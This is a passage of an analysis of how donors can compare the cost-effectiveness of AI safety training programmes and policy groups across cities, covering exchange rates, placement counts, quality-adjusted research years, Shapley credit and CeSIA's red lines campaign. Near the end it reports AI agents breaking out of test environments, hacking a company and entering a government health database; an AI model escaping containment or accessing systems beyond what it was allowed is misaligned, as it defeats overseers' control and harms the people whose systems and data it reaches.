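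### When the exchange rate moves

The main drawback of market exchange rates for a donor is that they can change quickly, while PPP rates move slowly. The World Bank attributes most sudden changes in price levels to currency movements. JILPT's figures imply, for example, that Japanese prices fell from 94 percent of the American level in 2020 to 63 percent in 2024. The dollar rose from about 107 yen to about 151 over the same period, so the same dollar grant covered some 40 percent more of a Tokyo team's payroll in 2024 than in 2020.

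Exchange rates can just as easily raise a team's cost in dollars. The euro rose from about $1.04 at the start of 2025 to about $1.17 at the end, so a staff-year in Paris that cost €75,000 throughout would have gone from $78,000 to $88,000.

Suppose the cheaper of the two invented teams receives a one-year grant of $750,000, and the dollar loses 10 percent against the local currency before the team has converted any of it. The $250,000 for computing and flights is unaffected if those bills are in dollars, but the local payroll rises from $500,000 to about $556,000. The team is then $56,000 short, or about half a staff-year, which is hard for a team of five to absorb.

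The team carries the exchange-rate risk if a grant is in dollars, and the donor carries it if the grant is in local currency. Whoever carries it loses when the dollar falls and gains when it rises. A large funder with grants in many countries can bear this risk more easily than a team of five, so there is a good case for fixing the grant in the currency of the payroll. If the grant is in dollars, the team can keep a reserve, or it can convert a year's salaries as soon as the money arrives, which protects it from a fall in the dollar but gives up any gain. Holding dollars in the hope that the local currency will weaken is less attractive than it looks, because a steep fall usually raises local prices and staff then need higher pay.

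None of this changes the comparison with Berkeley very much. After the 10 percent fall, the cheaper team costs $806,000 instead of $750,000, and its break-even ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.54. The local currency would have to rise to two and a half times its original dollar value for the two teams to cost the same.

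## What counts as an outcome, and how the choice changes the ranking

A donor can read a team's costs in its budget, but to measure what the team achieved, someone has to decide what to count. An organization that trains people can count at least six things: the people who take part, those who finish, those who go on to work in AI safety (placements), those who would not have done so otherwise, the years of research they do, and the reduction in risk that the research brings about. Each measure is closer to what the donor wants than the one before it, but harder to observe.

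### From participants to placements

Participants are easy to count, and the count shows how many people a programme can handle, but not what happens to them afterwards. Arkose, a nonprofit that held one-on-one calls with experienced machine-learning professionals, spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 78 percent said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is better evidence than attendance, but people can feel this way without ever changing jobs. When Arkose announced that it was closing for lack of funding, one reader asked whether it had tracked career changes or research publications among the people it called.

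Completions leave out the people who lost interest. They also reward a programme for being easy, or for admitting people who hardly needed it.

Placements sound more solid, but they depend heavily on the definition. MATS followed up the scholars in its spring 2024 extension, which let them continue their research after the main programme, and found 61 percent working full time on AI safety within five months. This seems to be the sum of 33 percent doing independent research, 22 percent pursuing a PhD and 6 percent working at technical safety organizations. Another 17 percent had not found employment. The placement rate is therefore 61 percent if independent researchers and doctoral students count as placed, and 6 percent if only jobs at safety organizations do. (The percentages fit a group of 18, so the 6 percent is probably one person.)

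Some published figures are forecasts. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that mentors thought 77 percent of the 56 scholars they evaluated could write a first-author paper at a top conference, and that 16 percent could found a safety organization. These ratings may help a funder choose whom to support, but a donor shouldn't add them to a count of existing papers and organizations.

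The choice of what to count can matter more than salaries. In another version of the invented example, both teams run training programmes. The Berkeley team costs $1.5 million a year and has 30 participants, 15 of whom find work in AI safety. The cheaper team costs $750,000 a year and has 60 participants, 10 of whom find work in AI safety.

| | Berkeley team | Cheaper team | Cheaper team's cost as a share of Berkeley's |
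|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per participant | $50,000 | $12,500 | 0.25 |
| Cost per placement | $100,000 | $75,000 | 0.75 |

The two rows compare the same teams and budgets but count different outcomes. The cheaper team costs a quarter as much as Berkeley's per participant, but 75 percent as much per placement. A donor who thinks its placements are worth less than 75 percent as much as Berkeley's should fund Berkeley.

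A count of placements still includes people who would have entered the field anyway. This matters most for selective programmes, because applicants good enough to get in often have other ways to start. Counting only additional researchers excludes them, but someone has to judge what each participant would otherwise have done.

### AI Safety Camp, counted five ways

Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, tried to make that judgment for AI Safety Camp in early 2024. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, though Holton investigated independently. Holton and Yagudin looked up the publications of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps and found that 48 had published on AI or AI safety. Only 21 had first published on the subject after the camp, not counting the camp project itself and any follow-up to it. Some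 of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field and might well have moved into safety anyway. Excluding them left 8 of the 101, or 7.9 percent.

The assessment also included a survey of participants from all the camps, and 24 of about 249 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start work in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer such surveys, so four out of 24 is probably too high a rate. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate is four out of 249, or 1.6 percent. Holton and Yagudin estimated the rate at 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence.

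AI Safety Camp has since asked donors for $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its twelfth edition. If about 100 people take part and do as well as earlier participants, the cost per outcome depends on which outcome is counted, as follows.

| What counts as an outcome | Rate | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | everyone | $1,260 |
| Any publication on AI or AI safety | 48 of 101 | $2,700 |
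| A first such publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | $6,100 |
| The same, without earlier research experience in the area | 8 of 101 | $15,900 |
| Calling the camp pivotal, with non-replies counted as "no" | 4 of 249 | $78,000 |

The most expensive of these outcomes costs about 60 times as much as the cheapest. Salaries differ far less than that between cities, so a donor can't learn the effect of location by comparing two programmes that report different kinds of outcome.

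Holton and Yagudin used the lowest and highest budgets that the camp was proposing at the time, and also assumed 100 participants:

$60,000 ÷ (100 × 5%) = $12,000 per additional researcher

$300,000 ÷ (100 × 10%) = $30,000 per additional researcher

These two sums give the assessment's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000. The range pairs the low budget with the low success rate and the high budget with the high one, which assumes that a bigger budget produces better results. That is plausible but untested. The opposite pairings give the wider range of $6,000 to $60,000 in Linsefors's calculation. The 5 to 10 percent success rate is already meant to exclude people who would have become researchers anyway, so discounting Linsefors's figures for them again would count them twice.

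The 7.9 percent figure is based on only eight people, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, at about 4 to 15 percent. The filter can also err in both directions. Some of the eight may not be additional, because a beginner who applies to a safety camp is already interested and might have found another way in. The filter also excludes experienced machine-learning researchers who switched to safety because of the camp, and anyone who went into policy or founded an organization without publishing. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* thought that four of the six people on their interpretability team had attended one of the camps. That suggests the camp reaches people whom employers want, though it doesn't show that they would otherwise have done something else.

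For comparison, Holton and Yagudin looked at the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds people working on AI safety. Its "upskilling" grants, which pay people to study, averaged $53,000 a year. Even if every such grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have become one, the camp would cost less on the headline range. But Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the two kinds of spending aren't really alternatives. The camp gives people a few weeks of part-time experience, and someone else usually pays for the rest of their training. A participant who went on to a $53,000 grant would have cost donors $65,000 to $83,000 in total.

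It matters even more who pays for the graduates' later work. Holton and Yagudin estimate that supporting a researcher on nonprofit grants costs roughly $80,000 a year. If a university or company employs the camp's graduates, the camp's donors pay nothing for their later research. If the same donors have to support them, the cost of the camp soon becomes a small part of the total, and where graduates work matters far more than where they trained. Holton and Yagudin chose Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research in Berkeley, as representative of the eight. They judged Lucius Bushnaq, at Apollo Research in London, the most impactful of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Both had gone from a cheap online programme to a hub, where each year of their work is paid for at hub rates.

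### MATS in Berkeley and London

MATS trains people for longer and spends far more on each of them. While raising money for its 2026 programmes, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the marginal cost of a fellow at $40,800. The average is probably higher, and the figure may be out of date. In summer 2026, according to MATS, a fellow got a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for the 12 weeks. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks or $8,000 on the others. Over 12 weeks, a technical fellow who used the whole computing allowance would cost about $62,000 ($18,000 in stipend and $44,000 in computing), before housing, meals, travel and staff time.

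Not every fellow will use the full amount, but the ceiling on technical tracks is twice the $8,000 a month that MATS offered in autumn 2026. If technical training keeps moving in this direction, programmes in cheaper cities will lose some of their cost advantage, just as technical research organizations there will.

MATS has trained more than 500 researchers. Of those who finished before 2025, 80 percent work in AI safety or security, and 10 percent have co-founded active start-ups in the field. Dividing the $40,800 cost per fellow by 0.8 gives $51,000 per alumnus working in the field. But about three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which the $40,800 probably doesn't cover. At the 2027 stipend, six more months would cost $38,400 per person in stipends alone. Adding that for three quarters of fellows raises the cost to $87,000 per alumnus working in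 the field.

This is still a cost per placement, and Holton and Yagudin found no estimate of how many of MATS's researchers were additional. If half of them would have worked in AI safety anyway, the cost per additional person is $174,000. That is nearly six times the top of AI Safety Camp's headline range, but the comparison leaves out what the people go on to do. Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If he is right, one fellow accounts for an entire research organization, yet a count of placements treats that fellow the same as someone who took a junior job.

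### WhiteBox in Manila

WhiteBox Research accepted 13 of 53 applicants for its first cohort in 2024. The participants' average age was 21, and ten of them went on to three months of guided research after more than two months of training. WhiteBox had raised $72,490 by then, which it expected to last until about the end of the cohort. That is about $5,600 per person accepted and $7,200 per person who reached the research phase.

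WhiteBox's fellows had some early success. One was on a team that won first place in a hackathon run by Apart Research, an organization that supports new researchers, and four others came third in another. In its original request, *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*, WhiteBox Research aimed to produce at least three people, besides its own team, who could do serious interpretability research. If the first cohort met that goal, each researcher cost about $24,000.

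By mid-2024 the team had more modest goals and attached probabilities to them. It gave a 54 percent chance that its fellows would solve or make substantial progress on at least four open research problems by the end of September, and a 79 percent chance that at least four fellows would be spending ten hours a week on relevant study or projects by the end of the year. It gave a 75 percent chance that at least one fellow would, because of the programme, get a research fellowship, job or grant that took up at least half of their working time. If exactly one did, that outcome cost about $72,000, more than twice the top of AI Safety Camp's headline range.

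The Long-Term Future Fund then approved $93,200 for a second cohort. Brian Tan, a co-founder, filed final reports on how two earlier grants were spent, in which he refers donors to a separate retrospective for the results. The reports list no placements, so they can't be used to calculate a cost per placement. WhiteBox Research appears to have wound down since. Tan now works for the careers organization 80,000 Hours and describes WhiteBox in the past tense, although WhiteBox's donation page is still up and describes its mission in the present tense.

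Kyle Reynoso, WhiteBox's former learning director, went on to a research fellowship at Pivotal Research, according to AI Safety Diliman's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*. Because Reynoso was a teacher rather than a fellow at WhiteBox, a count of participants who found research posts would not include this success, even though designing a course may be better training than taking it. AI Safety Diliman is a newer organization at the University of the Philippines, and Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) announced a demo day for its first governance cohort in May 2026. Training in Manila has therefore continued after WhiteBox, but it is unclear how much of it is due to WhiteBox.

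When making the first grant, Renan Araujo worried that investing in talent around existing hubs might be more cost-effective. He still thought the project was worth funding for its information value alone, because the field had experimented so little with programmes elsewhere. Donors get that information only if they can easily find out what became of the participants.

### Separating format from location

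| Programme | Format | Cost per participant | Furthest recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | online, part-time | $1,260 | additional researchers, $12,000 to $30,000 each |
| WhiteBox, first cohort | in person in Manila, part-time | $5,600 | people reaching the research phase, $7,200 each |
| MATS | mainly in person in Berkeley and London, full-time | $40,800 at the margin | alumni working in AI safety, $51,000 to $87,000 each |

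The two programmes outside the hubs in this table cost much less per person, but AI Safety Camp is cheap because it is online, not because of where it is based. It doesn't pay for participants' housing, food or travel, and it would save nearly as much if its organisers lived in London. The three camps that Holton and Yagudin studied were all virtual, so their results can't show how well an in-person programme in Belgrade or Manila would do.

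WhiteBox is a fairer comparison with MATS because both run in person, but most of the gap between them also comes from format. WhiteBox's fellows worked 10 to 15 hours a week and received about $178 for finishing the programme, while MATS pays its fellows to work full time. Counting everyone who took part in each phase, WhiteBox's first cohort put in between 2,700 and 4,100 hours, at $18 to $27 an hour. A MATS fellow who works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks puts in 480 hours, so the cost of $40,800 per fellow comes to $85 an hour. If that cost includes the summer 2026 stipend and the full computing budget, removing both leaves $13,800, or about $29 an hour.

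That is close to WhiteBox's cost. The comparison slightly favours MATS, because $29 is a marginal cost and WhiteBox's figures are averages that include the founders' pay. Still, most of the sevenfold gap in cost per participant seems to come from paying fellows and buying them computing time, which an organization could choose to do in any city. A donor can better estimate what location saves by comparing programmes with the same format, such as ML4Good's bootcamps, where the saving was about a quarter.

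### Quality-adjusted research years

In a count of additional researchers, a brilliant scientist counts the same as a mediocre one, and a forty-year career counts the same as one that ends after six months. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published models intended to correct for this. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability in the machine-learning community, at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs.

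*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the formula for one participant:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

The integral adds up the participant's work over the 60 years after the programme starts. Scientist-equivalence is 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. Ability and relevance are also multipliers, with 1 as the baseline. Research loses 20 percent of its value for each year of delay, so work done five years from now counts about a third as much as work done today. The benefit of a programme is the participants' expected QARYs with the programme minus their expected QARYs without it.

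The simplest example in the paper is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do would work on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme, they would work on something irrelevant to safety. Ignoring the discount and the other adjustments, each student contributes an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

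With all the adjustments, the models put undergraduate research stipends at 340 QARYs per million dollars and a student group at a top university at 140. They also include two hypothetical grants that pay a researcher directly to study trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted in an AI system. One of these, a year's funding for a talented scientist, comes out at 170 per million dollars, between the stipends and the student group.

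Several readers questioned the estimate that a $500,000 grant for one year of one scientist's work would produce 84 QARYs. The modelers rated trojans as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness and assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher, which together give 100 QARYs before discounting. One reader asked how they had estimated differences in ability, and another could not find the factor of ten in the published parameter files, where the ability settings all seemed to be 1. The paper describes most of its assumptions as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought".

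The ranking depends on that factor. The right-hand column below sets the ability of the directly funded researchers to 1 and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Programme | QARYs per $1 million, as published | With average ability for directly funded researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | 340 | 340 |
| One year of a talented scientist | 170 | 17 |
| Student group at a top university | 140 | 140 |
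| Five years of a PhD student | 35 | 3.5 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | 19 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Funding a scientist falls from second place to fourth, behind a summer course that had looked about nine times worse. But the four student programmes stayed in the same order as the modelers added each factor, though the gaps between them changed a lot. This makes sense because these programmes mostly train similar people for similar work, and weights that apply equally to two programmes cancel out in a comparison.

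Graduates of a programme in Manila and one in Berkeley may differ in average ability. A difference of even a factor of two or three could outweigh everything that the cheaper programme saves, and we can't tell from any cost model whether such a difference exists. The weight on relevance is even less certain. According to the paper, switching between two plausible views of which research matters can change the final result by a factor of 1,000.

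The age of the trainees can also change the ranking. Suppose the cheaper of the two invented teams trains undergraduates who start research four years later than Berkeley's trainees but are otherwise equally good. At a discount of 20 percent a year, their research is worth 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, as much. The cheaper team costs half as much as Berkeley, so if both produce the same number of researchers, the delay alone would make it worse value. Somebody who expects dangerous AI systems soon should discount later research even more heavily. Others think the most useful safety work will need more advanced models than exist today, in which case the delay matters less and might even help.

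Reduced risk is at the top of the ladder, and none of these programmes has measured it. It is the only outcome on the ladder that can be negative. Somebody who learns how AI models work and then takes a job making them more powerful might count as a placement but increase risk. WhiteBox listed this as a way its programme could fail and said it would not support people who wanted such jobs. Holton and Yagudin assumed that more safety research is good and that the camp does no harm. QARYs don't measure reduced risk either, because their weight on relevance is one group's opinion of which research reduces it.

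### Why policy outcomes resist the ratio

QARYs measure only technical research, so they don't count changes in the law. Cost per rule change is a poor substitute, as a recent proposal from Manila shows.

In Safe AI Philippines' *Building compute governance capacity for the Philippines Pax Silica hub*, two volunteer groups asked for between $10,000 and $50,000, ideally $30,000, to help Philippine officials update their controls on AI chips by the end of November 2026. The country is negotiating to host a large data-center site for Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains. Its export rules cover processors that score at least 70 on an old measure of computing speed. The applicants estimate that Nvidia's B200, a chip designed for AI, scores about 12 because it gives up the high-precision arithmetic that the measure is based on, so the rules miss the chips that matter most. The applicants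 say officials could fix this without a new law. They also want customs officers to be able to recognize AI chips, inspectors to check where the chips are, and companies to report how much computing power they hold.

A $30,000 grant costs $7,500 per rule change if all four changes happen and $30,000 if only one does. If none happens, which is a likely result for any small policy project, the cost per rule change is undefined. Even the figure of four is doubtful, because the inspectors' existing powers would extend to AI chips as soon as officials put the chips on the control list, so those two changes could be counted as one.

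Outcomes also differ greatly in value. A graduate of the accelerator run by Safe AI Philippines got the term "catastrophic AI risk" into a House resolution for the first time. This changed an official document, but a binding control on the export of AI chips would be worth many such changes. A ratio that counts each as one rule change would favor whichever organization gets the most phrases adopted.

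When a project's outcome count is zero, we can use expected outcomes instead. If a $30,000 project has a 20 percent chance of changing one rule, the cost per expected change is $150,000, and at 5 percent it is $600,000. But the probability is a guess, and it can be corrected only slowly as projects finish. If ten similar projects all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26 percent. The staff of a training programme with 100 participants a year can find out much sooner whether it works.

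For policy work, a donor probably does better to ask how much a particular rule would matter and how likely the team is to change it. A team in Berkeley could hardly do this work, because it depends on knowing officials and legislators in Manila. The lower cost of working there is a secondary benefit. Working closely with government also makes it hard to assign credit for success. Safe AI Philippines is one of ten civil society organizations advising a House working group on an AI bill, and if a good law results, all ten could claim credit for it.

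## How much credit belongs to one organization, and whose costs are counted

When ten organizations can all claim credit for the same law, a donor has to decide how to divide the credit and whose spending to include before comparing their costs. Both choices especially affect organizations outside the hubs, because many of them work with larger partners and rely on help that doesn't appear in their budgets.

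### Three rules for credit

The simplest rule gives full credit to everyone who contributed. Charities often use it without saying so, since it only requires them to show that they took part. For example, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA in Paris, writes in a CV that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. That may well be accurate, but any other programme that trained the same people can list them too.

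Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organization. The counterfactual share is based on the same comparison, made across a whole list of outcomes.

The third rule, the Shapley value, comes from the mathematics of cooperation. If the parties join a project one at a time, each party's marginal contribution is how much the result improves when that party joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over every possible order of joining. Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that donors should prefer this rule to counterfactual credit.

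Suppose that two groups, with budgets of $400,000 and $100,000, jointly propose a new rule to a government, and that the proposal succeeds only if both act. There would be no rule if either group had not acted, so each gets 100 percent of the counterfactual credit. A group's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the two orders in which the groups could join. Each group adds nothing when it joins first and the whole rule when it joins second, so each gets 50 percent.

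Now suppose either group alone would have been enough. Removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any counterfactual credit. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz would each have invented without the other. The Shapley values are still 50 percent each, because whichever group joins first gets full credit for the rule, and each is first in half of the possible orders.

| Cost per rule (larger group, smaller group) | Full credit | Counterfactual credit | Shapley value |
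|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups needed | $400,000, $100,000 | $400,000, $100,000 | $800,000, $200,000 |
| Either group enough | $400,000, $100,000 | undefined, as neither gets credit | $800,000, $200,000 |

When both groups are needed, each gets counterfactual credit for the whole rule, so the credit adds up to two rules and donors can overspend. Suppose the rule is worth $450,000. The larger group's donor spends $400,000 and counts a gain of $50,000, while the smaller group's donor spends $100,000 and counts a gain of $350,000. Together they spend $500,000 on something worth $450,000. Sempere describes twenty people who can either each be indispensable to one project worth 100 units or do separate projects worth 10 units each. If they all maximize their counterfactual credit, they choose the joint project and produce 100 units instead of 200. Shapley values avoid this double counting because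 they always add up to the actual total.

However, Shapley values can be the same in cases where a donor should act differently, as in the two rows of the table. If both groups are needed, cutting either one loses the rule, but if either is enough, a donor could cut the larger group, save $400,000 and still get the rule.

Shapley values also depend on how one divides the parties. In another of Sempere's examples, a state government spends $60 million on vaccinations and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders, which bring in another 500,000 people. If the government counts as one party, the charity gets half the credit for those people, so its cost per credited vaccination is $0.40. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets an eleventh of the credit, and its cost rises to $2.20 per credited vaccination.

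One can even treat each dollar as a party, as Sempere does in arguing that Shapley values lead donors to the best overall result. When both groups are needed, all 500,000 dollars are needed, so each dollar gets the same credit. The larger group then gets 80 percent of the credit and the smaller one 20 percent, and the cost per rule is $500,000 for either group, which is what the rule actually cost.

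A donor considering a single grant, when everyone else's plans are fixed, should use counterfactual credit because it measures what the grant will change. Donors who can plan together should compare the total cost with the total value. Shapley values are more useful for judging track records because they avoid giving each of ten organizations full credit for the same law.

### Whether distance raises the counterfactual share

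Organizations outside the hubs may have a higher counterfactual share because they have few alternatives nearby. This could be true of university courses and policy work as well as training programmes. According to Segerie's CV, Segerie created the first accredited course on the safety of general-purpose AI in the European Union, when almost no European university taught the subject. Most of the early students probably had no other course to take. Tom David, who asked donors for six months' pay for a small French policy team before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, argued that too little was being done to inform French decision-makers. Both men have an interest in making these claims, but the claims are plausible, and a donor can check whether another course or policy team existed.

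Of the two invented training teams, the one in Berkeley makes 15 placements a year and the one in the cheaper city makes 10. If 40 percent of the Berkeley team's placements and 60 percent of the cheaper team's are counterfactual, each team produces six placements a year that would not have happened without it.

Berkeley: $1.5 million ÷ (15 × 40%) = $250,000 per attributable outcome

Cheaper team: $750,000 ÷ (10 × 60%) = $125,000 per attributable outcome

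Each team has six attributable outcomes. The cheaper team costs 75 percent as much as the other per placement, but half as much per attributable outcome. If its counterfactual share were 40 percent, like the other team's, it would cost 75 percent as much per attributable outcome. At 30 percent, the two teams would cost the same. A donor can't assume that the share is higher outside the hubs. Somebody has to estimate it, as Holton and Yagudin did for AI Safety Camp by setting aside participants who already had relevant research experience.

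The share may also be lower, because a small organization may join an effort that would have succeeded without it. CeSIA reported at its launch that it was advising the French government on a national body for evaluating AI, the French equivalent of Britain's AI Safety Institute. David's request mentions work on a policy note that "led to the creation" of the same institute. Both may have helped, but a funder who gave each full credit would count one institute twice. Other governments had already set up similar bodies, so France might have done so without either of them.

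Training programmes have a less obvious version of this problem. Suppose an organization has one vacancy and three equally good applicants, who have nothing else to do. Removing one applicant changes nothing, so each applicant's counterfactual credit is zero. Sempere calculates Shapley values of 75 percent for the organization and about 8 percent for each applicant. A programme in Manila might therefore train someone who would never otherwise have become an AI safety researcher, and still add little to the field if that person gets a sought-after job in Berkeley. It adds more if its graduate fills a post that would have stayed empty. The same discount applies to graduates of Berkeley programmes, since they compete for the same jobs.

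Sometimes a local organization and a hub are both necessary. The researcher who worked in the Belgrade office and then applied to MATS, for example, may have needed both, and each could then claim full credit for the career. Most people who start outside the hubs and move to them have probably been through several programmes, so adding up the programmes' own counts will overstate the number of new researchers.

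### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA's largest campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, is a good test of these rules because it is ambitious and has a deadline. It began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign's website gives examples such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on AI systems that people can't shut down.

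CeSIA, which has a team of seven according to Segerie's CV, shared the work with other organizations. The launch press release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists two co-organizers, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, along with 20 partner organizations. The signatories include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the call at the General Assembly. Much of the campaign's influence came from people whose time and reputation CeSIA didn't pay for. One of the three organizers was also in the Bay Area, so the campaign can't be credited entirely to lower-paid staff in Paris.

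Late in 2025, CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a request on the funding website Manifund, sought money to turn the signatures into an agreement. It asked for at least $150,000 for the first half of 2026 and put the cost of a full year at about $400,000. With 30 days left, it had raised nothing on Manifund. CeSIA planned to persuade AI companies to adopt common risk thresholds and to find a government that would champion red lines at the UN. It considered France ideal because France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and has a permanent seat on the Security Council. CeSIA also said that other organizations active at the UN had told it they would not work on red lines, evidence that would support a high counterfactual share.

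The request listed seven levels of success. The lowest was learning something useful, the sixth was a UN resolution or G7 statement that mentions red lines, and the highest was a UN resolution that starts negotiations by the end of 2026.

Much of the planned activity took place. The campaign's website describes six workshops in five countries within six months and contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries. In March 2026, CeSIA and FAR.AI also brought Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies together in London to compare their risk thresholds. CeSIA had said it was finalizing funding from institutions. If that funding would have paid for the workshops anyway, a Manifund donor could take little credit for them, however much credit CeSIA deserved.

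France took up AI safety, but not red lines. On September 21, 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a call led by Finland and Norway, published as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". That is close to what CeSIA wanted, though the text doesn't mention red lines. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, France was not among the first signatories, but this did not mean it opposed the idea.

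Two days later France, then president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of the most advanced AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked the company Hugging Face, and that on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. Governments therefore had strong reasons to discuss AI safety even without CeSIA's campaign.

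On November 9, nine heads of state or government, including Emmanuel Macron, and nine companies signed the Paris Call. In the text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, and all the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models and managing risk. Both promises resemble what the red lines campaign asked for. But the declaration doesn't use the words "red lines", and it lists the Finnish and Norwegian call, but not the Global Call, among the efforts it builds on. CeSIA itself complained that the declaration lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

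The campaign demanded that governments reach a binding agreement by the end of the year. By early December they had not, and the UN was no closer to one. On November 25 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections. But the draft concerned the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

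A donor could still count the Paris Call as a partial success. Suppose that CeSIA spent the full $400,000 on its campaign in 2026. The cost of one such declaration is then:

| Rule for credit | Assumption | Cost per declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | CeSIA contributed | $400,000 |
| Shapley value | governments, companies and CeSIA are three necessary parties | $1.2 million |
| Shapley value | the 18 signatories and CeSIA are 19 necessary parties | $7.6 million |
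| Counterfactual credit | CeSIA raised the chance of a declaration by 10 percentage points | $4 million |
| Counterfactual credit | CeSIA raised the chance by 2 percentage points | $20 million |

A donor needs the counterfactual rows, but the public record gives little help in choosing between them. It doesn't show that CeSIA changed France's plans. The idea of being able to shut AI systems down was also around long before the campaign, which itself traces the idea to guidelines from 2018. But officials who had attended CeSIA's workshops may have known better what to ask for when the incidents of 2026 made governments want to act. The best way to find out would be to ask the people who drafted the declaration where their ideas came from.

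Paris salaries have a small effect compared with the spread of figures in the table. Doubling CeSIA's costs would double every figure, but the figures differ from each other by a factor of 50.

### Help that is missing from the budget

Unpaid work can make a small organization look more productive than it is. When it started, CeSIA had eight employees, three freelancers and "numerous volunteers", and its announcement named more than 20 further collaborators. If 20 people each gave half a day a week, they would do the work of two full-time staff. CeSIA's first budget covered six posts, so this would add a third to its labor without adding to its costs.

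Whether a donor should count volunteers' work as a cost depends on what the volunteers would otherwise do. The field loses nothing when a student gives up time they would have spent on a hobby, but it loses research when a safety researcher mentors a beginner instead, even if the organization pays nothing for the mentoring.

Suppose that researchers in the hubs give the cheaper team $150,000 worth of mentoring a year. At Berkeley's cost of $250,000 per staff-year, that is three people mentoring for one day a week each. Counting this time raises the cheaper team's full cost from $750,000 to $900,000 and its cost per attributable outcome from $125,000 to $150,000, which is 60 percent of Berkeley's instead of half. To match Berkeley's cost per outcome, the team now needs a counterfactual share of at least 36 percent, up from 30.

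Programmes in the hubs may use unpaid mentors too. If the Berkeley team gets the same $150,000 of help, its outcomes cost $275,000 each, and the cheaper team's cost 55 percent as much. A donor who counts mentors' time for only one team will misjudge their relative costs.

Curricula are different because other classes can reuse them without rewriting them. The founders of CeSIA, in Paris, created ML4Good's bootcamp, which organizers have since repeated more than 20 times in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. The cost of designing it belongs in an estimate of what the whole series cost, but not in the marginal cost of the next bootcamp. CeSIA also produced a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, with outside support. Ryan Kidd of MATS provided most of its early funding through Manifund, and more than 1,000 students around the world have used it.

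The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme, which supports education and training, has paid for some ML4Good bootcamps. If Erasmus+ paid €20,000 towards an average bootcamp, a private donor could cover the rest with €10,000, but the bootcamp would still cost €30,000 in total.

The private donor's figure is too low if the public money would otherwise have done something the donor values. Sempere corrects for this by subtracting the value of what the money would otherwise have done. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as good. The Against Malaria Foundation's counterfactual impact is $1 million + $400,000 − $200,000, or $1.2 million worth of nets. Similarly, if the €20,000 would have gone to courses that the donor considers half as valuable as the bootcamp,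 the donor's €10,000 produces €20,000 worth of benefit.

The correction can also go the other way. If Erasmus+ would have paid the full €30,000, the donor has only saved the European Union €10,000. Still, most of what Erasmus+ supports is unrelated to AI safety, so a donor who cares only about AI safety can reasonably treat most of its money as free. Access to such money is an advantage of working in Europe that is separate from low salaries.

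### Graduates who move to a hub

Alumni of CeSIA and ML4Good work at organizations including MATS Research, which works in Berkeley and London; the EU AI Office; the AI company Mistral; and LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal. Alumni who move to a hub earn hub salaries from then on, which can offset most of what donors saved by training them elsewhere.

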